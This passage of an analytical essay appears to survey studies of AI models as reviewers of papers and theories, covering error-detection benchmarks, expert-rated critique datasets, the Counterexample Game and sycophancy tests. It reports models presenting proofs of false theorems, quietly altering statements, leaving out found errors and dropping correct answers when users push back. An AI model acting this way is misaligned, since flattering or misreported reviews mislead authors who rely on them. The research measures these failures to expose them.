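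PAT divides the work instead. One model run sorts the pages into segments by theme, such as theory or experiments, and assigns more computation to the dense and difficult ones. Other runs then check one segment each, with the whole paper available for context. Splitting the paper helps because a model writes long chains of reasoning when it verifies a proof, and checking a full paper in one run can use up the space it has for them. A final run combines the reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to catch invented papers and theorems.

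Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on the part of SPOT closest to structural review, 29 errors in the equations and proofs of 26 mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). That is a gain of 34.5 percentage points, or 62.5% more errors found, though they describe it as a 34% improvement. In a paper on dual Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

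The test had only 29 errors, so PAT's true recall on papers like these could plausibly be from about 74% to 96%. PAT also used more computation than the single call, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from dividing the paper. The best result when SPOT appeared in 2025 was 21.1%, but the original grader required a closer match to the recorded error, so part of the improvement since then comes from more sensible grading. Some of these papers, or their withdrawal notices, may also have been in the models' training data.

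The largest gap is that Jayaram and colleagues do not report precision. They argue that a single model call on each paper at submission to arXiv would have caught more than half of these errors. That assumes each paper's authors would have picked out the right objection from whatever else the model listed.

### What authors reported

Google offered PAT to authors before the submission deadlines for STOC (a leading conference in theoretical computer science) in November 2025 and for ICML in January 2026. Both pilots ran on a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, so the 89.7% on SPOT doesn't apply to the tool those authors used. That version did find serious errors. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) quotes one author who describes a critical mistake in a proof as an "embarrassingly simple bug that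 evaded us for months".

*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that the ICML pilot covered about 4,500 papers and drew 869 survey responses. Among responding authors with theoretical results, 35.4% said that PAT had identified significant gaps in the theory that took more than an hour to fix. In the STOC pilot, the figure was 11.6%. Google's researchers suggest that ICML papers may be less rigorous because ICML is not a theory conference. They had also changed the tool between the two pilots.

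In both surveys, more than nine in ten respondents said they would use PAT again, but only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML found its feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact. Both can be true because an author can ignore several bad objections if another one catches a serious error. Respondents who reported problems most often mentioned wrong dates and outdated knowledge, badly parsed PDFs, and false claims that a proof was incorrect.

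The surveys leave out most of the people who used the tool. ICML received about 19 responses for every 100 papers, and authors who had fixed a proof with PAT's help had more reason to respond than those who had found nothing useful. If theoretical papers had the same response rate as the rest, and no nonrespondent's paper had a significant gap, the share with such a gap would be about 7% instead of 35.4%. The true figure is probably in between. The STOC percentages that Cohen-Addad and Woodruff published cover only authors who consented to publication. Satisfaction at ICML is also uncertain, because the retrospective reports that 73.3% found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while Google's later paper reports 90.7%.

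A larger or more representative survey still wouldn't measure recall, because authors can't report errors that both they and PAT missed. It wouldn't reliably measure false alarms either, since an author may spend an hour revising a proof that was already correct. When NeurIPS offered its authors a later version of PAT, *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)* (Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues) warned that the tool might flag correct statements or miss actual flaws.

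### Models and instructions in 2026

Zubeldia and colleagues show how much a detection rate depends on the instructions. They gave three models a one-sentence request for a referee report, then a detailed prompt of 978 lines that explained how to check mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. The table shows the share of planted errors each model found:

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed prompt |
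|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The detailed prompt helped the weaker reviewers most. It probably doesn't need to be so long, because GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning errors with a concise version.

The effect was even larger for Claude Code, a programming agent that can run calculations and fetch papers. With Claude Opus 4.7 and the short prompt, it just read each paper and replied, and found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 substantial Python scripts and found 61.0%. It had the same tools both times, but used them only when the instructions told it how to check the paper.

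This helps explain why studies reach such different conclusions about the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2.4% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers with the short prompt and 45.2% with the detailed one. On SPOT, it found 55.2% in a single call and 89.7% as part of PAT. The errors in the two benchmarks differ, so the prompts and the extra computation do not account for the whole increase from 2.4% to 89.7%. Still, a model's detection rate means little without the instructions the model was given.

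Instructions also affected results in an early experiment by Liu and Shah, covered in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025). They planted one error in each of 13 short computer science papers, and a model found seven. Xi and colleagues note that GPT-4 did worse in that experiment when the prompt asked for a general review than when it asked specifically for errors.

Litvak tested the newest models in that study in June 2026. GPT-5.5 found 71 of the 100 planted errors with high reasoning effort and 66 with none. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in March, found 42.

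The highest figures come from models released later in 2026. A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave 15 models three reports of medical trials with planted faults in their methods, such as flawed randomisation. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the faults, GPT-6.1 Sol 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*. The weakest model found more than half. Memory is unlikely to be the main explanation for these results. The three reports date from a 2008 experiment, so the models could have seen them, or discussions of them, in training, but the best result was 99% in a further test with 58 trials published in 2026.

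These results make it unwise to judge current critics by FLAWS or the older SPOT scores. But they do not show that a late-2026 model would find 96% of the flaws in a new theory. Medical researchers have detailed guidelines for what a trial report must contain, and a model can check a report against them item by item. There is no such list for a new framework in philosophy or AI safety. Recall also does not measure how many sound passages the model wrongly criticized.

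### Which faults models find and miss

Obvious errors are easier to find than subtle ones, but the best systems in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues still found 57–73% of the subtle errors. These included a wrong sign on a minor term and a number that differed slightly between the abstract and the body.

Strong models do well when the paper itself contains the evidence of an error. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found 79.5% of the numerical errors and 75.6% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers. In the machine-learning papers, it found 91.1% of each. Weaker systems can miss even these errors. In *ProReviewer* (2026), a reviewing system built on a small model found 27% of the reasoning errors planted in 115 papers. Its failures often involved inconsistent numbers or reversed cause and effect.

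Models also raise the most false alarms about mathematics. Across the stronger systems, Zubeldia and colleagues judged 30% of the mathematical objections to unaltered astrophysics papers to be false, and 67% of those to machine-learning papers. For general objections the figure was 3%. They based the mathematical verdicts on computer algebra and checks of physical units, and an automatic check may misread an argument. Even so, an author has good reason to work through a disputed step in a proof before changing it.

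Errors in citations are harder to find because the critic has to know or read another paper. GPT-5.5 with the detailed prompt found 57.8% of them in machine learning papers but only 18.2% in astrophysics papers. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models know the machine learning literature better, and that more of the errors in that field could be caught with general knowledge of it. Their own system, which had to retrieve and read the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics.

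*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that models gave slightly higher review scores and detected fewer errors when they were given a paper's figures as well as its text.

Missing text seems to be the hardest error for models to find. Seven of the 100 errors were missed by every system Litvak tested, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, no system flagged that Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (a public plan made before a study) and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked.

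This result is worrying for theoretical proposals, where the most damaging fault is often a premise the author never states. A hidden premise differs somewhat from a deleted sentence, because a careful reader can sometimes discover it by trying to make the argument valid, but in both cases the critic has to notice that something is missing. The 2025 survey of automated review also reports that models were weak at detecting deeper theoretical flaws and overstated conclusions, although the models it covers are now old.

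### What a critic's silence is worth

If a critic finds no serious flaw, the proposal is more likely to be sound, but how much more depends on the critic. Let *p* be the chance of a serious flaw before the review, *r* the critic's recall and *f* its false alarm rate. If the critic raises no serious objection, the chance that the proposal is nevertheless flawed is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

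The selective critic in the earlier table raises no objection to 80 proposals, eight of which are flawed, so the absence of an objection lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 10%. With the same 10% false alarm rate but a recall of 12%, about what Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved on the astrophysics papers with the short prompt, the chance would fall only to 19.6%. With a recall of 90%, about what PAT achieved on SPOT, it would fall to 2.7%. If a critic objects to sound and flawed proposals equally often (*r* = *f*), the absence of an objection doesn't change the chance of a flaw.

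The result also depends on how likely a theory is to be flawed before review. Suppose that 60% of ambitious new theories by inexperienced authors have a serious flaw. If the selective critic reported no serious flaw in one of them, there would still be a 40% chance that it had one. A second critic that also reported none would lower that chance further, but by less than the formula suggests if the two tend to miss the same flaws.

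Critics almost always object to something, so it is usually more useful to check whether a critic objected to a particular step, such as the lemma on which the main theorem depends. If it did not, the relevant recall is its recall for the kind of error that the lemma could contain. When a critic that finds 91% of mathematical errors in machine-learning papers raises no objection to a step, that gives some reassurance that a calculation is correct, but very little that no premise is missing.

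A review can also omit an error that the critic found. In some of *ProReviewer*'s failures, the system had recorded the planted error in its log but left it out of the final review. In other cases, the critic didn't check. Claude Code had access to arXiv throughout the astrophysics test, but its records show that it never retrieved a cited paper, so the lack of an objection to a citation was weak evidence that the citation was correct. An author can guard against this by asking the critic to list which steps it checked and how, and by looking at the record of what it did.

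## Objections that no proof or experiment can settle

Researchers who plant errors in a paper, such as a reversed sign, know what a critic should find. But many proposals in philosophy and AI safety depend on judgements about whether a definition captures a concept, or whether an argument should persuade someone who doubts its conclusion. For example, readers have to judge for themselves whether Gettier's job applicant, whose justified belief is true only by luck, refutes the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Measuring a critic's competence on such questions requires a standard other than a list of known errors.

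### Grading the critique instead of the conclusion

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about the quality of an argument for or against it. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right action is the one that does the most total good. Philosophers have not settled whether it is true. Suppose Alice proposes it, and Bob objects that it fails when the total good is infinite. If Alice said nothing about infinity, Bob has made a solid point about an unusual case. If she limited her theory to finite cases, his objection is nearly irrelevant, and both a utilitarian and an opponent can see that. This is easier to judge than whether utilitarianism is true, because they only need to decide how much Bob's objection weakens the text Alice wrote.

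Cooper and colleagues therefore collected 951 critiques of 442 written positions on topics such as ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them, and five other raters scored smaller shares. A short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. Each critique received seven scores from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Meaning of a score of 1 |
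|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything in the critique is true |
| Clarity | A careful reader can tell exactly what the critique argues |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to an argument (so 0 is best) |
| Single issue | The critique concentrates on one problem |
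| Overall | The critique refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

Under the scoring rules, some things that can make a critique look impressive earn it little or no credit. Saying "Most philosophers reject this view" adds nothing to a critique's strength, and neither does a general complaint that the position's claims are unjustified. If a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. They also give little credit for a point the position's author must already have known, such as that a policy could have unspecified downsides.

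### Why raters multiply strength by centrality

The product of strength and centrality measures how much of the position the critique refutes. A product of 0.25 means the critique should lower a reader's belief in the position from 100% to 75%.

Suppose a position gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, each with a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting one reason lowers this to 50%, a fall of one third, so an attack on that reason alone has a centrality of about 1/3. If the attack succeeds completely, its strength is 1 and the product is 1/3. If the critic instead attacks both reasons but refutes only one, centrality rises to 1, because the conclusion would lose all its support if both reasons failed, but strength falls to 1/3. The product stays the same, as it should, because the conclusion's probability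 has fallen by the same amount.

Multiplying centrality by strength also removes an ambiguity about which claim a critique targets. A critique might argue that a voting system is bad because it violates a vital criterion, when the violation is real but the criterion hardly matters. One rater may take the target to be the central claim that the system is good, which the critique barely weakens, and score centrality as 1 and strength as 0.1. Another may take the target to be the unimportant claim that the system meets the criterion, which the critique refutes, and score them as 0.1 and 1. The product is 0.1 either way. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they did not try to settle disagreements about the two scores separately.

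An author can use the same calculation to sort a model's objections. One moderately strong objection to the main assumption may deserve attention before several strong objections to sentences that don't matter.

### How the raters handled disagreement

When two raters gave very different scores, they discussed the critique. A rater who had overlooked something could add a new rating with an explanation, and the original rating stayed in the dataset.

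Four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two others scored part of the set. They then discussed the results for seven or eight hours over two meetings, under instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. On the critiques everyone had rated, each rater's initial scores differed from the group's final average by 0.064 to 0.149, and the final scores differed by 0.044 to 0.065. Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of a text or different views about how much detail a critique needs. In one case, raters disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct but still came to agree closely on how strong the critique was.

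Three large disagreements remained among the raters. One was about a critique of the view that only other people's actions can make someone unfree. The critique was that it is odd to call a person unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because some raters found this comparison more compelling than others did. Another disagreement was about the critique that forced ethnic mixing of neighbourhoods conflicts with people's right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters could not agree whether anyone proposing such a policy would already have taken that right into account.

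So a small group of experts can apply a common standard fairly consistently if they take enough time. It is less certain that philosophers in general would apply the same standard, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. Before the meetings, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her scores with the best model judges' ratings available as a second opinion. Her scores moved much closer to the eventual average, from a distance of 0.123 to 0.077, but her impression was that most of the improvement came from looking again rather than from the models.

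### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

David Hume doubted that anyone could derive a statement about what ought to be from statements about what is. One item in the dataset is an argument that claims to do it, which comes from the philosopher Mark Nelson:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

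The conclusion follows from two premises that appear to describe facts, one about what a person believes and the other about whether her beliefs are true.

A weak critique in the dataset accepts that the argument is valid but objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The premise uses the word only to report what Aunt Dahlia thinks. Someone who believes that nobody has any moral obligations can accept premise 1 after hearing her talk about Bertie, just as someone who doesn't believe in ghosts can accept that a neighbour does. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05.

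A strong critique is that premise 2 implies a moral claim. The argument works only if Aunt Dahlia's true beliefs include her moral ones, so premise 2 implies that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it. Someone who denies all moral obligations can't accept premise 2 once they have accepted premise 1. The same experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the weak critique 0.9. It correctly wrote that premise 1 is grammatically a description of a belief, which is why the critique fails. But it then wrote that the premise brings in moral content through what Aunt Dahlia believes, and concluded that the critique effectively refuted the argument. This was one of the model's largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. Putting worked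 examples in the prompt made models more thorough and prevented some of these errors.

Both critiques have the same verdict, that the argument does not get from "is" to "ought", so an author who only counted verdicts would give the weak critique as much credit as the strong one. The difference matters when the author tries to repair the argument, because an author who believed the weak critique would reword premise 1 and leave the moral claim in premise 2.

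Philosophers are still debating the example. A talk listed in the programme of the AAP 2026 philosophy conference argues that Nelson's premises use the word "ought" as well as mention it, on a theory of truth where calling a belief true amounts to asserting it oneself. This gives some support to the idea that the premises contain an "ought", but only by relying on what premise 2 says about truth, which the weak critique does not mention.

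### How well models grade critiques

Cooper and colleagues ranked models by how well they could order critiques of the same position. If a model prefers the critique that Emery Cooper rated lower, its error is the difference between her two scores. Preferring a critique she rated 0.43 to one she rated 0.45 costs only 0.02, while preferring the weak Aunt Dahlia critique to the strong one costs 1. These are the average errors of some of the models, all from 2025 or earlier:

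| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random scores | 0.173 |

The margins of error are about 0.02, so the order of neighbouring models means little, but newer and larger models generally did better. They still did worse than a fellow expert. On a different measure that used all seven dimensions, Caspar Oesterheld's scores for 209 critiques differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208.

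*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) expanded the dataset to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions and named it LMCA. According to Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, a model's LMCA score is now the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85. In August 2026 the best models were still well below that, but scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected models to approach the limit in about a year.

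Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had no clear advantage in the 2025 tests. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, each pair with one model that reasoned this way and one that didn't. The reasoning model did better in six pairs, worse in three and the same in one, and all the differences were smaller than the margin of error. Their best guess is that companies train models to reason mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

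However, the prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without additional reasoning wrote some out. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later study on the same dataset, Claude Opus 4.8 had an average error of 0.065 when it gave a score immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first. These results are compatible, since a little reasoning may help while more adds nothing. An author who asks a model to judge an objection should at least have it reason before giving a verdict.

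The dataset has limits that make the models' scores hard to interpret. Its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model could score well by recognising a style. The raters did not see who had written each critique, but they could often guess. Many positions had only one critique or only bad ones, which limits the comparisons. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* also acknowledges that only a small minority of the items concerned AI safety or decision theory.

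Style can also lead a model to overrate a bad critique. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined critiques that experts had rated 0.1 or lower. The open model Qwen 3.6-27B gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the 58 written by models and 10% of the 42 written by people. After training on expert ratings, it scored none of them that high. The sample is small, and the model-written critiques came partly from a search for ones that model judges misjudge, so the rate for ordinary model critiques is probably below 29%. The result is still a reason not to use a model without this training as an adjudicator, because it may approve the objections that most need rejecting.

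Other tests need fewer expert ratings. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), two judge models used Trudy Govier's criteria to assess how other models defended their answers to 200 dilemmas. The criteria require premises to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. The judges agreed in 89.6% of 3,389 cases, and people settled the remaining 352. But most of the models rarely failed a criterion, and two judges that approve nearly everything will agree most of the time. If people reviewed only the disagreements, they also could not have caught mistakes that both judges made.

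Another test is whether a model's answers are consistent. Cooper and colleagues ask one run of a model for the probability of a claim A, and another run for the probability that A and B are both true. If the second probability is higher, at least one answer must be wrong, even if nobody knows whether A is true. Passing the test doesn't show that the model's reasoning is good, because its answers can be consistent and still be wrong about A.

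### The Counterexample Game

A review involves more than rating a critique, because the author also has to revise the proposal and someone then attacks the new version. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) automated this cycle in *The Counterexample Game* for 20 concepts, ten nouns (such as "friend" and "weed") and ten verbs (such as "to lie" and "to forgive").

Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple first definition of each concept. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". One model instance then described a counterexample, and another revised the definition in response. The revising model had instructions not to change the subject, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions. Some chains of definitions ran for 50 rounds and switched at random between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In other chains, Claude Opus 4.5 did both tasks for ten rounds.

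Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students each judged 60 of the counterexamples Opus had produced. On average, they accepted 32% as valid, while Opus accepted 60%. Their individual verdicts differed from Opus's in 108 of 300 comparisons, and in 96 of those Opus accepted a counterexample that the person rejected.

A human rater agreed with 90% of Opus's rejections of counterexamples but only 47% of its acceptances. An author could reasonably use Opus to discard bad counterexamples, but would have to examine the ones it accepted.

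The chain for "game" contains one good counterexample and one doubtful one. The first definition was "an activity done for fun". A counterexample described a stressed professional who plays poker without enjoying it, and everyone accepted that poker is still a game. A later counterexample described children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people said this was not a game, but Opus accepted the counterexample and cited how developmental psychologists and game theorists use the word. Cooper's raters would have given no credit for that appeal to authority.

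### How false objections lead to needless repairs

Opus evaluated the counterexamples only after the chains were complete. Each chain therefore ran with a proposer and a critic but no adjudicator, and the revising model had to change the definition whether or not the counterexample was good.

A revising model that accepts a mistaken counterexample can make a sound definition longer without improving it. In one case, a definition of "neighbour" required close proximity, and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. The human raters and Opus all rejected the counterexample, because two miles can be close in the countryside. If the revising model had accepted it and added "or the nearest household, at any distance", a hermit in the desert would be the neighbour of someone a hundred miles away. The next critic could correctly point this out, and the next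 revision might add a maximum distance, with an exception for islands.

Something like this seems to have happened in the 50-round chains. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average and increasingly resembled lists of special cases, despite the instruction against listing exceptions. Opus's ratings of their accuracy rose slightly over the first two rounds and then levelled off. The share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48% at the start to 9% at the end. Since Opus was more lenient than the human raters, the true share was probably even lower.

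A falling share of valid counterexamples could mean that the definitions were improving, since a perfect definition would have none, but then the accuracy ratings should have kept rising too. A critic's invalid objection also doesn't show that a definition is sound. The first definitions were simple enough for a philosopher to fault most of them quickly, yet fewer than half of the first counterexamples in these chains were valid.

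Opus did better when it played both roles, with 36% valid counterexamples over ten rounds. Even so, six or seven of the ten revisions in an average chain responded to a case that Opus itself later rejected. Some revisions apparently undid earlier ones. In the chains for "expert", the requirement that an expert understand underlying principles was added or removed about four times per chain.

Showing the models all the earlier counterexamples and revisions did not help. Of Opus's counterexamples, 35% were valid with that history and 36% without it. So starting each round with a fresh critic does not solve the problem either, because the definition it reviews still contains every earlier mistake. A fresh critic did, however, catch errors in one of *ProofCouncil*'s mathematical proofs.

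### Human experts disagree too

One could reply that the human verdicts are hardly a reliable standard. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Two of the philosophers agreed on 57% of the cases, but given how often each said "valid", they would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so their kappa was only 0.10. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 across all ten pairs of philosophers, and from 0.23 to 0.46 between Opus and individual philosophers. Between Opus and the majority verdict, it was 0.42. By this measure, Opus agreed with the philosophers about as well as they agreed with one another.

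The reply is right that not every disagreement with a human rater is a mistake by the model, and Drucker and Mahowald themselves differ on whether such concepts have a single correct definition. But kappa does not show which way the disagreements run. Opus was the more lenient side in 96 of 108 cases, and asking it again is unlikely to remove a tendency to accept too much. That tendency matters more than the kappa to an author revising a definition, who would make nearly twice as many revisions by acting on every counterexample Opus accepted as the average human rater would call for.

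Human disagreement can also be informative. One definition of "to accuse" was "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of five people accepted the counterexample, and one thought the remark was an accusation and the definition covered it. The fifth pointed out that the definition could mean either saying that someone did a thing which is in fact wrong, or saying that they did it and that it was wrong. A majority vote would have accepted the counterexample and missed this ambiguity.

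The raters in the Counterexample Game often gave brief, intuitive verdicts, while Cooper's raters used a detailed rubric and spent hours discussing their differences. This may partly explain why Cooper's raters agreed so closely. It would be worth having people rate Drucker and Mahowald's 60 counterexamples using Cooper's approach, to see how many of the disagreements remain.

### Revising a framework through many rounds

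Repeated revision has also made results worse in other kinds of work. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, describes an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure programs to improve them. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. In *FinLFQA* (2025), every model tested gave worse answers to financial questions after revising them using its own feedback. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell as it kept refining its answers, while a vote among separate attempts became more accurate as the number of attempts grew. It attributes the decline to errors in earlier drafts, which make similar errors more likely in later reasoning.

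Repeated criticism doesn't always make answers worse. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), models working on mathematics problems continued to correct wrong answers over successive rounds and spoiled few right ones. Adding an explicit critique before each revision raised one small model's score on a set of competition problems from 65.0% to 67.5%. But a mathematics problem has a definite answer, and a model can often test a suspected mistake by redoing the calculation, which isn't possible when revising a definition of "friend."

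A framework for AI safety is probably more like a definition than a mathematics problem. Nobody has run the Counterexample Game on whole frameworks, and newer models may play it better than Opus 4.5 did. But the results still give an author reason to be suspicious of a framework that has been through 50 rounds of model criticism. Its definitions may be full of conditions added to answer invalid objections, and the critic's failure to find another valid objection may only mean that the text has become hard to attack. Each new condition is also one more thing for the author to defend, and for readers to understand before they can object.

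The author can avoid much of this by judging each objection before revising anything, and by recording the case that prompted each change. If a later reader convinces the author that a case was not a real counterexample, the author can remove the condition it prompted. The author can also retest the recorded cases after each revision, checking, for example, that the new definition still handles the stressed poker player. Rated accuracy in the Counterexample Game stopped rising after the second round, so it makes sense to keep an early version and ask a knowledgeable reader whether the latest one is better, without saying which is which.

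## What sways the reviewer besides the argument

People tend to expect a revision to be an improvement, so a reader comparing two drafts of a theory does better not to know which is newer. A model critic's verdict can also depend on things other than the argument, including how the author words the request, how firmly the author answers an objection, which model wrote the draft and how the draft looks. Tests with planted errors mostly miss these influences because they involve no author who argues back or hopes for a good review. So a critic that catches most planted errors may still let a fault pass when the author seems sure of the theory.

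### Asking for a proof of a false theorem

An author who asks for help proving a claim implies that the claim is true. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test of what models do when they are asked to prove a false claim. The test is part of MathArena, a platform on which researchers from ETH Zurich and Sofia University compare models' mathematical abilities.

Each month, a Google model takes statements from the abstracts of new mathematics papers and alters them to contradict the originals while still looking plausible. It may reverse an implication or claim that a conjecture is true when the paper disproves it. Automatic filters and a human reviewer reduce about 300 candidates to about 50. The tested models then receive each false statement with a simple instruction to try to prove it. Because the papers are new, a model is unlikely to have seen the true version in training.

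A model gets two points for identifying the statement as false or reporting that it has no proof, and none for presenting a proof of the statement as written. It gets one point for proving a version it has changed without saying so, perhaps by adding an assumption it describes as standard, but none if that version still contradicts the paper. These undisclosed changes can mislead an author, who may end up with a valid proof of a different theorem. The grader, also a model, doesn't have to follow any proofs, since a proof of a false statement must be wrong somewhere.

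The table compares the results with the same models' answers to ordinary research questions, which MathArena also takes from new papers:

| Model | Research questions answered correctly | Score on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |

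GPT-5.4 and Gemini answered about the same share of the research questions, but GPT-5.4 scored more than twice as high on the false statements, so mathematical ability can't fully explain the scores. The jump from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 shows that a single release can change this behaviour a lot, so the low scores may not apply to models from late 2026.

The scoring would give full marks to a model that answered every request by saying it had no proof. *Euston* (2026), which is about training models out of this kind of agreement, avoids the problem by adding a test with 200 true and 200 false statements. A model that rejected all of them would score 50%. The paper also uses 30 competition problems to check whether the training has made the model worse at mathematics.

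### Asking whether the theorem is true

The MathArena researchers also tried a neutral question. They gave models 56 of the false statements and the true originals, and asked whether each was true or false. Gemini recognised 60.7% of the false statements as false and 81.3% of the true ones as true, so as a critic it would have a false alarm rate of 18.7%.

On the same false statements, Gemini had scored only 13.8% when told to prove them. The two figures are not directly comparable, because guessing would be right half the time on a true-or-false question. Still, Gemini called false statements false three times as often as it called true statements false, so it could tell them apart to some extent but rarely did when asked for a proof. Even with the neutral question, all three models in this experiment were better at recognising true statements than false ones, which suggests that they still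 leaned towards accepting what they read.

Self-correction helped less. The researchers let each model criticise and revise its proof up to twice. Gemini's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8%, Step 3.5 Flash's from 7.1% to 27.8%, and GLM 5.1's only from 12.1% to 12.5%. In the outputs the researchers read, models mostly tried to repair the flawed proof instead of rejecting the statement. An author should therefore ask whether a claim is true before asking for a proof of it, preferably in a separate conversation.

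Other tests have found the same weakness. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) recounts that the strongest model tested on BrokenMath, a 2025 collection of false theorems, "proved" about 29% of them, and that countermeasures reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* reports on SOOHAK, for which 64 mathematicians wrote 439 new problems. Of these, 99 contain a contradiction or have no clear answer, and no model identified the flaw in even half of the 99. Larger models with more time to reason solved more of the ordinary problems but were not correspondingly better at noticing the flawed ones. These models, too, were older than the current ones.

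### Giving way to the author's reply

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what its user says or seems to want. In a review, it becomes a problem when the author answers an objection. A critic should withdraw an objection if the answer is good, so a fair test of sycophancy has to keep the answer the same and change only how it is presented to the critic.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions. For each model, they chose questions on which it disagreed with another model and was right about half the time. In one version, they sent the other model's full reasoning as the user's next message in the same conversation. In another, they showed the first model both answers side by side and asked it to pick the more accurate one.

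Seven of the eight models switched more often when the challenge came from the user. The exception was GPT-4o mini. Kim and Khashabi also tried shorter challenges that gave no reasoning at all. The averages were:

| How the challenge reached the model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% |
| User's message with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
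| User's message with only the other answer, in formal wording | 16% | 32% |
| User's message saying "The answer should be C" | 76% | 93% |

A flat assertion was more persuasive than a complete argument. One possible reason is that "The answer should be C" sounds like a teacher reading from an answer key, and a model might sensibly defer to someone who has one. But an author defending a theory can sound just as certain without knowing whether the theory is correct.

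The models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and in a sample of the full arguments, those that changed their answers tended to be better reasoned. When the models changed an answer, they rarely apologised, and instead altered or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer. If a model reviewer withdraws an objection and explains why fluently, an author could easily mistake this for a considered change of view.

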